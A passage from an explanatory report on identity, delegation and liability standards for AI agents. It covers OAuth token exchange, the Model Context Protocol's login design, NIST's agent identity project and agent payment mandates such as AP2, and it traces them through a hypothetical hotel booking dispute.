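The first two lines give the issuer and the intended recipient, `sub` identifies the customer, and `exp` is the expiry time. The `act` fields list the actors, with the most recent outermost. So the booking company's agent is acting now, and the travel firm's agent acted before it. Neither a C2PA manifest nor a Web Bot Auth signature has a standard place for this history.

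### Earlier actors are "informational only"

Jones and colleagues require the hotel, as the token's recipient, to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the booking. Earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the hotel had banned the travel firm because of the false garden, it would have to ignore the firm's inner entry and judge the request by the customer, the scope and the booking company.

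The rule keeps the hotel's decision simple. It restricts only access decisions, so a court could still read the inner entry as evidence. But because the entry never affects a booking, people have little reason to check it. If an authorisation server dropped or garbled it, bookings would go through as before and the error could go unnoticed, as faulty handling of new TLS versions did for years. The standard also does not say whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear once or twice, so two servers might record the same events differently.

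The accuracy of the history also depends on the honesty and competence of the authorisation server. The server normally signs the token as a whole, and the agents do not sign their own entries. If the travel firm denied involvement, the hotel's only evidence would be what the server had written.

### What gets lost between the two agents

The chain may never exist, because the token that identifies the second agent is optional in an exchange. Without it, the new token identifies only the customer, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even when an agent identifies itself, the server decides whether to record both parties.

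The customer's instruction is also lost. A scope is a short label whose meaning each service defines for itself. The label `bookings:create` cannot express conditions such as "up to 300 euros" or "free cancellation", so even a perfect chain would show only that the customer had authorised a booking. The booking company could argue that this covers a non-refundable room.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, replaces these labels with structured permissions. The NIST post describes it as a response to coarse scopes. The hotel could define one field for the maximum price and another for cancellation terms, and the customer could see both on the approval page. This would probably have prevented the dispute, but the hotel would have to define the fields, and both agents' software would have to pass them on.

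The token exchange standard also does not require authority to narrow at each step, though it lets a server issue a narrower token. Otsuka and colleagues treat narrowing as the defining constraint of delegation, since otherwise a second agent could gain powers that the customer never gave the first. If the first token allowed one booking and the second agent also asked for permission to spend the customer's loyalty points, the standard would not stop the server from granting it.

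The two tokens are also independent once the exchange is over. If the customer withdraws the request a minute before the second agent pays, the server could cancel the first token while the second remains valid until it expires. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a cancellation may be desirable, but they leave it to each implementation.

Finally, the hotel might not keep the token. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead, since a thief could use a token found in a log. For privacy, they also prefer tokens whose contents only the authorisation server can look up. If someone asks the server about an expired token, its standard reply is only that the token is no longer active. By the time the dispute reached court, the chain might survive only in the private logs of the server's operator, which in this example is the hotel refusing the refund.

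### The five questions

Kasselman and colleagues would make up for some of this with compulsory logs. Each entry would have to include the agent's identifier, the person it acted for, the action requested, the decision and a timestamp. The logs would have to reveal tampering, but each company would decide how long to keep them. If every company followed this advice, the records of the booking could show the following:

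| Question | What tokens and logs could show | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | The agent's identifier | The model and the system prompt |
| Which running copy? | The process that sent the request, if each has its own credential | The customer's chat, if one process handles many chats |
| Who operated it? | The company whose domain the identifier uses | The travel firm, if it rented its agent from another company |
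| Who authorised the act, and within what limits? | The customer and the scopes | The price limit and the cancellation condition |
| What was done, and in what order? | The order of the actors and the logged times | The messages between the agents |

Schemes for recording who authorised an agent identify the running copy better than the schemes for photos and website visits do. They use SPIFFE, a framework that many companies already use to give each running program a short-lived credential.

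### Is an agent just another program?

Kasselman and colleagues call an agent a "workload", the industry's word for a running program, and argue that existing standards can serve it. The group includes people from Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, as well as Brian Campbell, who helped write the token exchange standard. Companies already run OAuth and SPIFFE, and their security staff know how to cancel a credential or read the logs. If each developer invented a separate identity system for agents, a hotel, for example, would have to support all of them or choose a few.

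The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, also opposes starting afresh. It told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm, and that new work should concentrate on what makes agentic AI unique, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that agent identity needs a design from first principles, because human identity systems assume a lasting individual. Anyone can copy an agent thousands of times, change its instructions between tasks, or run it with no memory of the previous task. They say OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no working method for delegation through a chain of agents.

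In its *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Astral (2026) accepts OAuth and SPIFFE for agents inside a company but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which a holder can prove control of without relying on one central issuer. The argument applies directly to the travel firm, the booking company and the hotel, because they have no common IT department. Kasselman and colleagues address the same problem with a draft OAuth method by which one company's authorisation server accepts a grant from another's, though each server must still decide which others to trust.

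Several proposals fall between these positions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a framework that extends OAuth with signed agent credentials, so that users can restrict what an agent may do while keeping a clear chain of accountability. MCP-I, an extension of a popular protocol for connecting agents to tools, would have agents carry signed proof of delegation. A W3C community group wants a registry where a company could look up an agent before dealing with it.

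New identifiers seem less justified than new records. Both companies in the travel case already have domain names that could identify their agents, but the customer has no signed copy of the limits that each agent received. An OAuth extension could provide one, but the existing standards don't.

### Proposals to repair the chain

Two drafts before the IETF try to fix the actor chain without replacing OAuth. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), from companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. They propose six versions of a chain. In some, the server only declares the chain, while others include cryptographic proof.

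The versions also differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees. A booking company may not want the hotel to know which travel firms supply its customers. But if the company could choose a version that hid earlier actors, the customer might need a court order to see the most important part of the chain.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses two problems with the `act` field. The field's form varies between kinds of token, and there is no standard way to indicate whether an actor is an AI agent or another type of program. Without such a standard, even a complete delegation chain might not show that an AI made the choice.

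Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which are useful after a request reaches a company. If the booking company's system consists of several programs, one of them can obtain a token tied to a particular booking and its price. A thief who stole the token could not use it to book a more expensive room. But the token is tied to the booking the agent requested, which may already differ from what the customer wanted.

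Another remedy is for the authorisation server to ask the customer again, which it could do by sending a message to their phone describing the non-refundable room and waiting for approval. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click inside the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation until the server has confirmed it. They acknowledge that the existing method does not suit approvals in the middle of a task. The NIST post warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading. Asking the customer to confirm each purchase seems reasonable, but asking them to confirm each search would soon cause this fatigue.

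### The Model Context Protocol

The test of these ideas will be the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024. The program that offers a tool, such as a hotel search, is called an MCP server. The protocol's login design changed three times in its first year:

| Version | Login design | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the standard | Developers made their own arrangements |
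| March 2025 | OAuth, with the MCP server normally acting as the authorisation server | Small tool developers had to run a login system |
| June 2025 | A separate authorisation server, and tokens made for one particular MCP server | Companies could use their existing login systems, and a dishonest server could not reuse a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | An agent program can identify itself by the address of a page on its developer's website | Developers no longer had to register each program with each login system in advance |

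These substantial changes show that an early choice in a young protocol is not necessarily permanent. The June version reversed the March one within three months. But each revision left older software out of date. The November version keeps an earlier registration method for compatibility, and agents and servers compare version numbers when they connect to agree on one that both support.

By December 2025, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. Their developers can ignore a new optional feature, and a compulsory one would break connections until both client and server had updated. MCP's login design is also optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from that computer's settings, so much MCP use involves no OAuth token.

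Since the June change, the login system behind an MCP server has determined what a token contains. If MCP's maintainers wanted every token to list the whole chain of agents, the companies that sell login systems would have to cooperate. Some are moving in this direction. FusionAuth added token exchange in version 1.70, years after the IETF published the standard for it, and promotes it for AI agents that act for users.

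MCP forbids a server from passing the token it receives to another service. This is good security practice, but it means the server needs a second token to call the hotel's service. The protocol does not require that token to identify the agent or the customer, so the hotel may know only which MCP server called it.

### What NIST has done so far

NIST opened its project in February 2026 with a concept paper on agent identity, which lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards NIST might apply. NIST also asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them.

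These are the right questions for the travel case, but NIST chose to start its project with agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The travel booking passed between three companies, and a method that works inside one company might not work when a booking passes between companies.

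*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the project as "planned" and reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. In the meantime, NIST published the August blog post and, in September, finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Protecting tokens also protects the evidence, because a thief's bookings would otherwise be recorded under the agent's name. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in the series. Its title uses Kasselman and colleagues' term for their model.

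The intended result is a practice guide with working examples, not a new standard. The guide could still matter a good deal, because many companies will probably copy the examples. If those examples come only from inside single companies, the gaps between companies may become normal. The US government is in a similar position. In August 2026 the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that it had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

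### How firmly is delegated access locked in?

As of December 2026, OAuth is locked in. Email providers, banks, workplace software and now MCP depend on it, and no single body could persuade them all to switch. This does little harm to accountability, because OAuth allows new fields, which the IETF's OAuth working group can define. Much of the software that checks tokens ignores fields it doesn't recognise.

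The `act` chain is much less fixed. A new specification can make the chain complete and verifiable while keeping the rule that earlier actors are informational for access decisions. The companies that run authorisation servers would bear the cost and get little of the benefit. Old servers would keep issuing tokens without the chain, and the hotel would probably accept them to avoid losing bookings.

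Token exchange is also a gateway, because it can convert one kind of token into another. This lets companies with different systems work together, but each conversion can lose information.

Sharing a password with an agent may be the hardest habit to change, because no specification or committee governs it. A person who stops can no longer use the agent on sites that offer no alternative, and a site has little reason to build one until many agents would use it. Some users in Farrell and Saloner's model are in a similar position, each waiting for the others to switch. Payment companies may be able to change this for purchases, because they can set conditions for both the shop and the agent.

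The 2020 design is understandable, because its examples involve services calling other services, and few people then expected a chain of AI agents from unrelated companies to spend a customer's money. The choice is harder to defend in MCP, because the `act` field and Rich Authorization Requests both existed when its maintainers adopted OAuth in 2025. They could have required tokens to name both the user and the agent, and recommended structured limits for tools that spend money. But many login systems might not have supported this, and a stricter rule could have led more developers to use API keys instead. MCP could still introduce the requirement for purchases alone, which would require changes to relatively few tools.

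## What do agent payment standards settle about responsibility for a purchase?

Card networks already have rules for who loses money when a purchase goes wrong, and merchants must accept those rules to take card payments. Payments may therefore get workable rules for AI agents before websites or login systems do.

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The card network's rules determine whether the bank or the merchant takes the loss. Visa's rules apply to merchants as well as to the banks on both sides of a payment. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, notes that merchants with too many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor.

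Card networks also need new rules because their existing ones don't fit purchases by agents. They sort online purchases into those a cardholder makes and those a merchant makes with earlier permission, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that an agent's purchase fits neither group, because the cardholder is absent and may never have dealt with the merchant. Security checks can also block a legitimate agent because it can't receive a code by text message.

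Visa added rules for agent purchases to its rulebook on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says a company that offers agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits in that instruction and keep records. Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents that month, and FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard was setting its conditions through its products instead.

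### Four designs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol appeared on 29 September 2025. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created it, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The protocol's website lists ChatGPT as the first AI platform to use it. When a user buys something, OpenAI sends the card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment provider. The allowance specifies a maximum amount, an expiry time, the merchant and one checkout session, according to the protocol's *Delegate payment*. The provider returns a token that works once and only within those limits.

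Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025, building on the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of data that the agent signs: its intent to browse or buy, whether the customer has an account with the merchant, and optional payment details. The merchant checks the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

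Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that can carry spending controls. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026, though it is still a version 0.1 draft. According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent combines the customer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one record.

| Scheme | Who signs or approves | Does it record the user's limits? | Does it name the agent? |
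|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 v0.2 | The user or the agent's provider, then the merchant and the agent | Yes, in set fields | It records the agent's key and leaves identity to other systems |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The AI platform authenticates with a secret API key | Only for one checkout | The payment provider can identify the platform |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | Not in the three kinds of signed data | Yes, through Visa's registry |
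| Verifiable Intent and Agent Pay | The user, with a biometric check | Yes | Agent Pay identifies registered agents |

These efforts have only partly merged. FIDO's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as a foundation for further evaluation and development. FIDO does not list the other two protocols among its starting contributions. A merchant could still combine schemes, for example by using Visa's protocol to recognise an agent and AP2 to check what the agent may buy.

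### The hotel booking in AP2

Suppose the customer in the travel case lowers the limit to 200 euros and still wants free cancellation, and the booking company's agent buys a non-refundable room for 180 euros. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would handle the purchase like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. It sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen such as a wallet app that runs on ordinary code and not on an AI model.
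2. The customer approves them, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. The hotel signs a checkout, which lists the room, the price and the terms.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which accept that checkout and authorise the payment.
5. The hotel checks the purchase against the customer's limits, and so does the credential provider, which supplies the card details. The hotel and its payment processor then issue signed receipts.

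The documents refer to each other by hash, so nobody can attach the customer's permission to a different booking. In this case the main fields might contain the following:

| Document | Signed for or by | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Customer | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The hotel |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Customer | `checkout.line_items` | One double room |
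| Open Payment Mandate | Customer | `payment.amount_range` | At most 20,000 euro cents |
| Both open mandates | Customer | `cnf` | The public key of the booking company's agent |
| Checkout | Hotel | `total_price` | 180 euros |
| Checkout | Hotel | `return_policy` | Non-refundable |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | `checkout_hash` | A hash of the hotel's checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | `payment_amount` | 18,000 euro cents |
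| Both receipts | Hotel and its processor | `status` | Success |

Every check passes because the price is under the limit, the merchant is correct and the customer gets one double room. The hotel's checkout proves that the room was non-refundable, but no signed document shows that the customer asked for a refundable one. According to its documentation, AP2 version 0.2 can limit a checkout only by merchant and items.

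If the hotel sold its refundable rate as a separate item with its own code, and the mandate listed only that code, the hotel would have to reject an order for the non-refundable room. If it accepted the order anyway, the Open Checkout Mandate and the hotel's checkout would together prove the breach, and the receipt would prove that the hotel had accepted the order.

AP2's first version addressed this more directly. Its Intent Mandate had a `required_refundability` field, set to true in the AP2 example, and a plain-language description of what the user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) listed refundability among the settings AP2 had standardised. The example has no separate field for a price limit, so the customer's 200 euros would probably have appeared only in the description. Version 0.2 records the price precisely but has no standard field for refundability.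 The change was only partly a step backwards, because the first version concentrated on purchases that the user approves in person and left purchases in the user's absence for later.

### What the mandates prove and who holds them

The mandates show who authorised the act, and within what limits, better than an ordinary OAuth token does. That is the fourth of the five questions, and the mandates help less with the others. As with Web Bot Auth, the agent's key doesn't identify the model and need not identify the running copy. It can be traced to the operator only if another system, such as Visa's registry, links the two. The receipts help establish the order of events because they must include the time of issue.

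AP2 also fixes part of the handover problem. Because the mandate contains one agent's key, the booking company's agent could not use a mandate issued to the travel firm's agent. The booking company would have to get the customer's approval itself, which would give the customer a chance to see the limits before anyone spent money. This protection exists partly because version 0.2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, so a later version that adds delegation could remove it.

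The signature is also weaker than it looks in one of AP2's two trust models, because the agent's provider can sign for a customer who has no digital credential. In the travel case, the booking company would then be vouching for what the customer had approved, even though the company may be at fault.

The customer may also have trouble getting the evidence. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant, but not the customer, as the parties that may be able to produce the Checkout Mandate. The customer's bank might hold the Payment Mandate, but that contains only a hash of the hotel's terms. The customer might therefore have to ask the two companies in the dispute for the evidence against them. The specification sets no retention period for the documents.

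### Who pays for the non-refundable room?

AP2 does not specify who bears the loss. Its first version included a guide to likely disputes and left each payment network to set its own liability rules.

Under Visa's rules, the customer would probably have to pay for the room at first. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The agent had permission to book, and the hotel supplied the room it had sold. The customer could then claim the money from the booking company, but Goodwin expects such claims to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

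Under American law, a debit card payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. With a credit card, the consumer can also dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. In practice the merchant usually bears that loss. The hotel could defend itself with the mandate, which shows that the purchase was within every signed limit. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, the Checkout Mandate is meant to protect the business (Universal Commerce Protocol).

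American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This promise would help this customer most, but the customer would need an American Express card and the booking company's agent would have to be registered.

The agent's operator may bear none of the loss. Goodwin points out that large merchants can shift the risk to the agent platform by contract, while small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. An independent hotel would probably count as small. Even if someone else repays the hotel, the dispute still counts towards the networks' chargeback limits, as Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, warns.

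Better mandates would not end these disputes, because no list of limits would cover every condition that matters to a buyer. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction but books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The networks' dispute systems are also not ready to handle mandates as evidence. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no field for the content of a mandate. Suresh concludes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article from a payment processor, that liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud.

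### Live purchases and announcements

AI agents have made real purchases, but few published figures show how many. On 2 July 2026, Visa announced live purchases in Europe involving more than 30 card issuers and four merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com. TinyFish doesn't say how many transactions took place, but reports that lastminute.com's chief executive called it "early days". These purchases used Visa's own protocol and passkeys, so they aren't evidence that merchants accept AP2 mandates.

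Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in Europe in March 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports a first payment in Hong Kong with HSBC and an extension to the United States, Australia and India. A first payment shows that the technology works but is little evidence of how many people use it.

Much of the remaining activity is preparation, such as Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants in controlled conditions (Visa). Visa's ordinary network handles more than 300 billion transactions a year, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*.

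### Could mandates work for other acts?

The AP2 documentation suggests that its authorisation model could apply beyond payments. In principle, a mandate could cover any request that another company has to accept, such as cancelling a contract or changing a delivery address. The recipient would check the request against the user's signed limits and return a receipt.

This approach doesn't work for the travel firm's photo, because every AP2 limit needs a rule that ordinary software can evaluate. Software can compare 180 with 200, but it can't easily decide whether an edit makes a hotel look better than it is. The firm also publishes the photo on its own website, so no merchant or bank checks the mandate beforehand.

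A bank can also return a 180-euro payment, but most other acts by an agent, such as publishing a personal attack, can't be undone this way. Some payments lack this remedy too. FBT Gibbons notes that x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins (digital tokens usually tied to a currency), has no chargebacks. AP2 supports x402, so a customer could have full proof of a breach but no payment network to appeal to.

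Massar objects in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2 has no procedure for a person to return goods or open a dispute without an agent. A shop can create its own procedure, but if standards for other acts copy AP2, people could have to rely on the agent they are complaining about.

### How locked in are agent payments?

As of December 2026, the mandate formats are easy to change because few known purchases depend on them and FIDO has not finished its specifications. AP2 replaced its Intent Mandate after about seven months. Card network rules are much more established because banks and merchants worldwide have contracts based on them. Visa can still change its own rules, as it did in April, but changing consumer protection law would take legislators or regulators.

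Visa (2026) describes its gateway, Intelligent Commerce Connect, which was in a pilot in April, as a way for merchants to accept several agent protocols through one integration. But an allowance from the Agentic Commerce Protocol has no standard field for refundability, so a gateway could not pass a customer's requirement for a refundable booking to a hotel that uses AP2.

Dropping the refundability field looks like an avoidable mistake, since the earlier version had one. AP2's maintainers, or now FIDO, could restore it as a new type of limit without changing the version number of the mandates. That would be easy today, but once thousands of hotels have software that checks only price, merchant and item, each would have to update before the customer could rely on the new limit. A hotel that could not check it might send the purchase back to the customer for approval, which AP2 allows, but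 most hotels would probably support the field only if a card network required it.

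## Which design decisions are still open, and what would each one close off?

AP2's missing refundability field affects one format, and one group can restore it. Six other open decisions affect several schemes. The IETF, W3C, C2PA, FIDO and NIST each control parts of those decisions, so a choice by one body can narrow what the others can do.

### What should an identifier name?

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agent identity by how long each lasts. A model keeps its identity until its developer retrains it. A configured agent, meaning a model with a particular system prompt and set of tools, keeps its identity for a session or a task. A running process may last only minutes, and delegated authority lasts as long as the permission behind it. Identity could also be tied to the operator, which usually lasts longer than all four.

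Suppose the booking company rents its agents from a platform that creates a new one for every customer. The customer opens a chat at 10:00, the agent books the room at 10:12, and the platform deletes the agent at 10:20. Eight months later, the dispute reaches court. What the court can learn depends on which identifier the hotel logged:

| Identifier in the hotel's log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
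|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | The model, which many other companies may use | The booking company and the chat |
| The operator's web address | The booking company | Which of that day's chats led to the booking |
| A number for the session | One particular chat | Everything, unless someone kept a record of what the number meant |

The operator's address and the session number are much more useful together. Hommrich (2026) raised a similar issue on a W3C mailing list in April 2026, noting that agents on hosted platforms may have no lasting identity because the platform creates them for each session. Hommrich is developing did:trail, an identifier scheme in which the organisation that deploys an agent registers itself and signs for its agents. Anyone could then check an agent's credential without the platform's help.

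*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding an agent's available tools to the record, because what an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that expire and that an agent cannot pass on, and for a new check when the underlying model changes. It leaves organisations to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. For example, a customer might ask an agent to watch prices for a week and then close the chat. The credential could expire, move to a new session or require the customer's approval again. Asking again before any purchase seems safest, since the customer's plans may have changed.

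A session number also proves little if someone can copy the agent together with its secret key. Otsuka and colleagues say nobody can enforce that a running copy is unique without tying it to hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys bound to hardware, plus a counter that goes up with each signed act. If two copies somehow used the same key, the hotel might notice a number it had already seen.

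No single body is deciding what an agent's identity should refer to. NIST's project has left open whether the identity should be fixed or end with the task, while Web Bot Auth in effect identifies an agent by the owner of the page that lists its keys. Adding session numbers beneath an operator's name later would be fairly easy, because old software could ignore them. Starting with session numbers alone and adding operators later would be much harder, because the early records would not identify anyone the customer could sue.

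### Who may issue and revoke identifiers?

Each of the main options gives a different party the power to cancel an agent's identity:

| Who issues the identifier | Who favours this | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a web address, by publishing a key | Meunier and Major, for Web Bot Auth | The owner |
| An issuer on a trust list | C2PA | The issuer, or whoever edits the list |
| A registry run by a company | Visa, for payments | The registry's operator |
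| A registry on a blockchain | Developers of Ethereum standards such as ERC-8004 | Whoever the registry's program allows |

Publishing a key is the most open of these, but it suits companies with their own websites. A student who runs an agent on a laptop may have no stable web address, so a company would have to publish the key for them and could then cut them off.

A blockchain is a shared database that no single company can rewrite. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has one registry for agents' identities, one for their reputations and one for independent checks of their work. These registries would help an honest travel firm that a large company wanted to exclude. But an entry can belong to a blockchain account with an unknown owner, so the customer would still need a link from the entry to a legally registered company.

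Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final. Some projects use draft standards anyway, but few of the 20 surveyed explicitly implemented ERC-8004. Cost is another obstacle for agents that last one session, because creating one common type of programmable Ethereum account costs about 18 times as much as a simple transfer. A booking company would not want to create one for every chat.

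The IETF is working on a way to connect two of the schemes. The *Registry and Signature Agent card* draft would let an operator publish a page with its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The page would share its set of field names with the pages that MCP programs can use to identify themselves to login systems, so one page might serve both purposes. The draft would also create a public registry, but it would list only the field names, so nobody would need permission to add an agent.

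The IETF charter for Web Bot Auth set August 2026 as the deadline for submitting practical advice to operators, but the group didn't adopt its main draft until September, so there is still time to change it. Later, moving to another kind of issuer would mean rebuilding the lists websites use to decide whom to admit.

### What happens to agents that stay anonymous?

A website can refuse agents without a name, treat them like any other visitor, or ask them to prove good standing anonymously. Rescorla and Barnes propose the last of these. If the travel firm's agent wanted to read the hotel's cancellation terms, their system would work like this:

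1. The agent registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vouches for agents. The anchor publishes its conditions, which might be that the operator is a registered company or pays $100.
2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to the hotel's site, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the agent holds a valid endorsement, which does not reveal the endorsement itself.
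4. The proof includes a value that stays the same for this agent, this site and this period, but is different elsewhere. The site can therefore spot an agent that comes back for a second credential, but two sites can't work out that they had the same visitor.
5. The site issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

Suppose ten agents that the anchor vouches for visit the hotel's site in a day, and the site allows each one 200 requests. If one agent tries to make 10,000, the site stops it at 200 and the other nine are unaffected. If the site instead set a single limit for all the anchor's agents, that agent could use up the others' share.

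But the hotel can't ban that agent, because the agent can get a new credential when the next period starts. The hotel can only refuse the anchor, which would shut out the other 499 agents too. Rescorla and Barnes's system doesn't support lists of named bots or audits of what a bot did, because both require knowing which bot it is. They accept these limits so that sites can't single out bots they dislike, such as a shop blocking a price-comparison bot or a housing site blocking a bot that looks for discrimination.

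The anonymity is also stronger than a promise to keep names secret, because nobody can link the agent's visit to the endorsement it received, even if the hotel's network company is also the anchor. The anchor could not identify the visiting operator even under a court order, although an internet address or other traces might still reveal it. This rules out the compromise Chan and colleagues suggested, in which an intermediary holds the name until a court needs it.

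Cloudflare and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge are developing a related system for people, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), and plan to submit the protocol for standardisation (Tarre, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, 2026). A site that already knows a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that sites now block people who use private windows or VPNs because they look like bots, which is the motive for the system. CyberInsider reports that the design can also hide which site vouched for a visitor.

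*PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (rud.is, 2026) objects that archives, security researchers, feed readers and users of less common browsers may have no relationship with any issuer. It also expects people to collect and misuse tokens in bulk, and warns that this could lead to demands for proof of approved hardware. Rescorla and Barnes partly support the worry about concentration. They say the simplest way to make an agent's credentials work everywhere is to have only a few anchors.

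A reasonable compromise would let agents read pages anonymously but require a name when they place an order. A hotel has little need to know who read its cancellation terms, but a customer needs to know who bought the room. Neither the signed nor the anonymous proposal requires a site to offer both kinds of access.

This decision could be settled quickly, because a few network companies and browser makers could turn on a default for a large part of the web. They could turn it off just as easily, but adding new anchors would be harder once most sites had settled on the same few. The anonymous proposal is at an early stage, and its text includes a warning that it has not had significant security analysis.

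### Who keeps the logs, and for how long?

Kasselman and colleagues' advice leaves each company to decide how long to keep its logs. Where the law sets a minimum, it is often six months. China's labelling measures set that minimum for some records, and the EU's AI Act sets it for the logs of high-risk systems, a category that probably doesn't include a hotel booking agent.

A six-month retention period may be too short even for an ordinary holiday. If the customer books on 5 December for a stay that begins on 10 July, the companies could delete their logs on 5 June, five weeks before the customer arrives and can discover a problem. It would be better to start the retention period when the service ends.

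Keeping all the logs for longer would create risks, since they may contain private conversations. Companies could instead keep the identifiers, signed limits and times for longer than the text of the chat. Those records would usually be enough to show whether the agent exceeded its instructions, though not always why.

A company that keeps its own logs can also change them. *Mandato* (2026) proposes linking the log entries in a chain, so that changing an old entry would break the links after it, and anchoring the chain with trust services that existing EU law recognises. Without an outside anchor, the company could quietly rebuild the whole chain. The paper describes a planned evaluation, so the design's practical value is still uncertain.

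Public logs would go further. In August 2026, someone asked members of a W3C mailing list to review the design of a public log of AI agents' credential events, modeled on Certificate Transparency, which made false web certificates visible. This seems workable for operators' long-term keys, since an operator might replace its key only a few times a year. The travel firm could watch the log for keys someone else registered in its name.

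A public log of every session would be harder to justify. A booking company with 100,000 sessions a day would add 36.5 million entries a year, and its competitors could count its customers. The company could instead combine the fingerprints of a day's records into a single value, as Certificate Transparency does, and publish only that. To prove later that a record was included, it would need to show about 17 other fingerprints, roughly 544 bytes.

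This would stop the company from changing a record after publication, but the company could still leave a record out. The customer would therefore need a copy of the record at the time of the booking. The counter in *Agent Authenticator* might also help, because if the company produced acts 41 and 43, a court would know to ask for act 42.

No standards body has a deadline for deciding how long companies should keep logs. A legislator, a card network or a large customer could impose a longer retention period at any time, and companies would mostly need more storage to comply. But a new rule could not restore logs they had already deleted.

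### How will signature algorithms be replaced?

Most signatures in these schemes rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. C2PA version 2.3, from December 2025, allows seven signature algorithms, and none is designed to resist such a computer. C2PA's choices also depend on COSE, an IETF signature format. C2PA left out one newer family of hash functions because COSE had no signature algorithms that used it.

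Two C2PA rules would make it difficult to replace signature algorithms. Tools must not support any algorithm missing from the official lists, and validators must reject a manifest that uses one. These rules prevent an attacker from passing off a weak signature. But if a new camera used ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024, existing validators would reject its photos.

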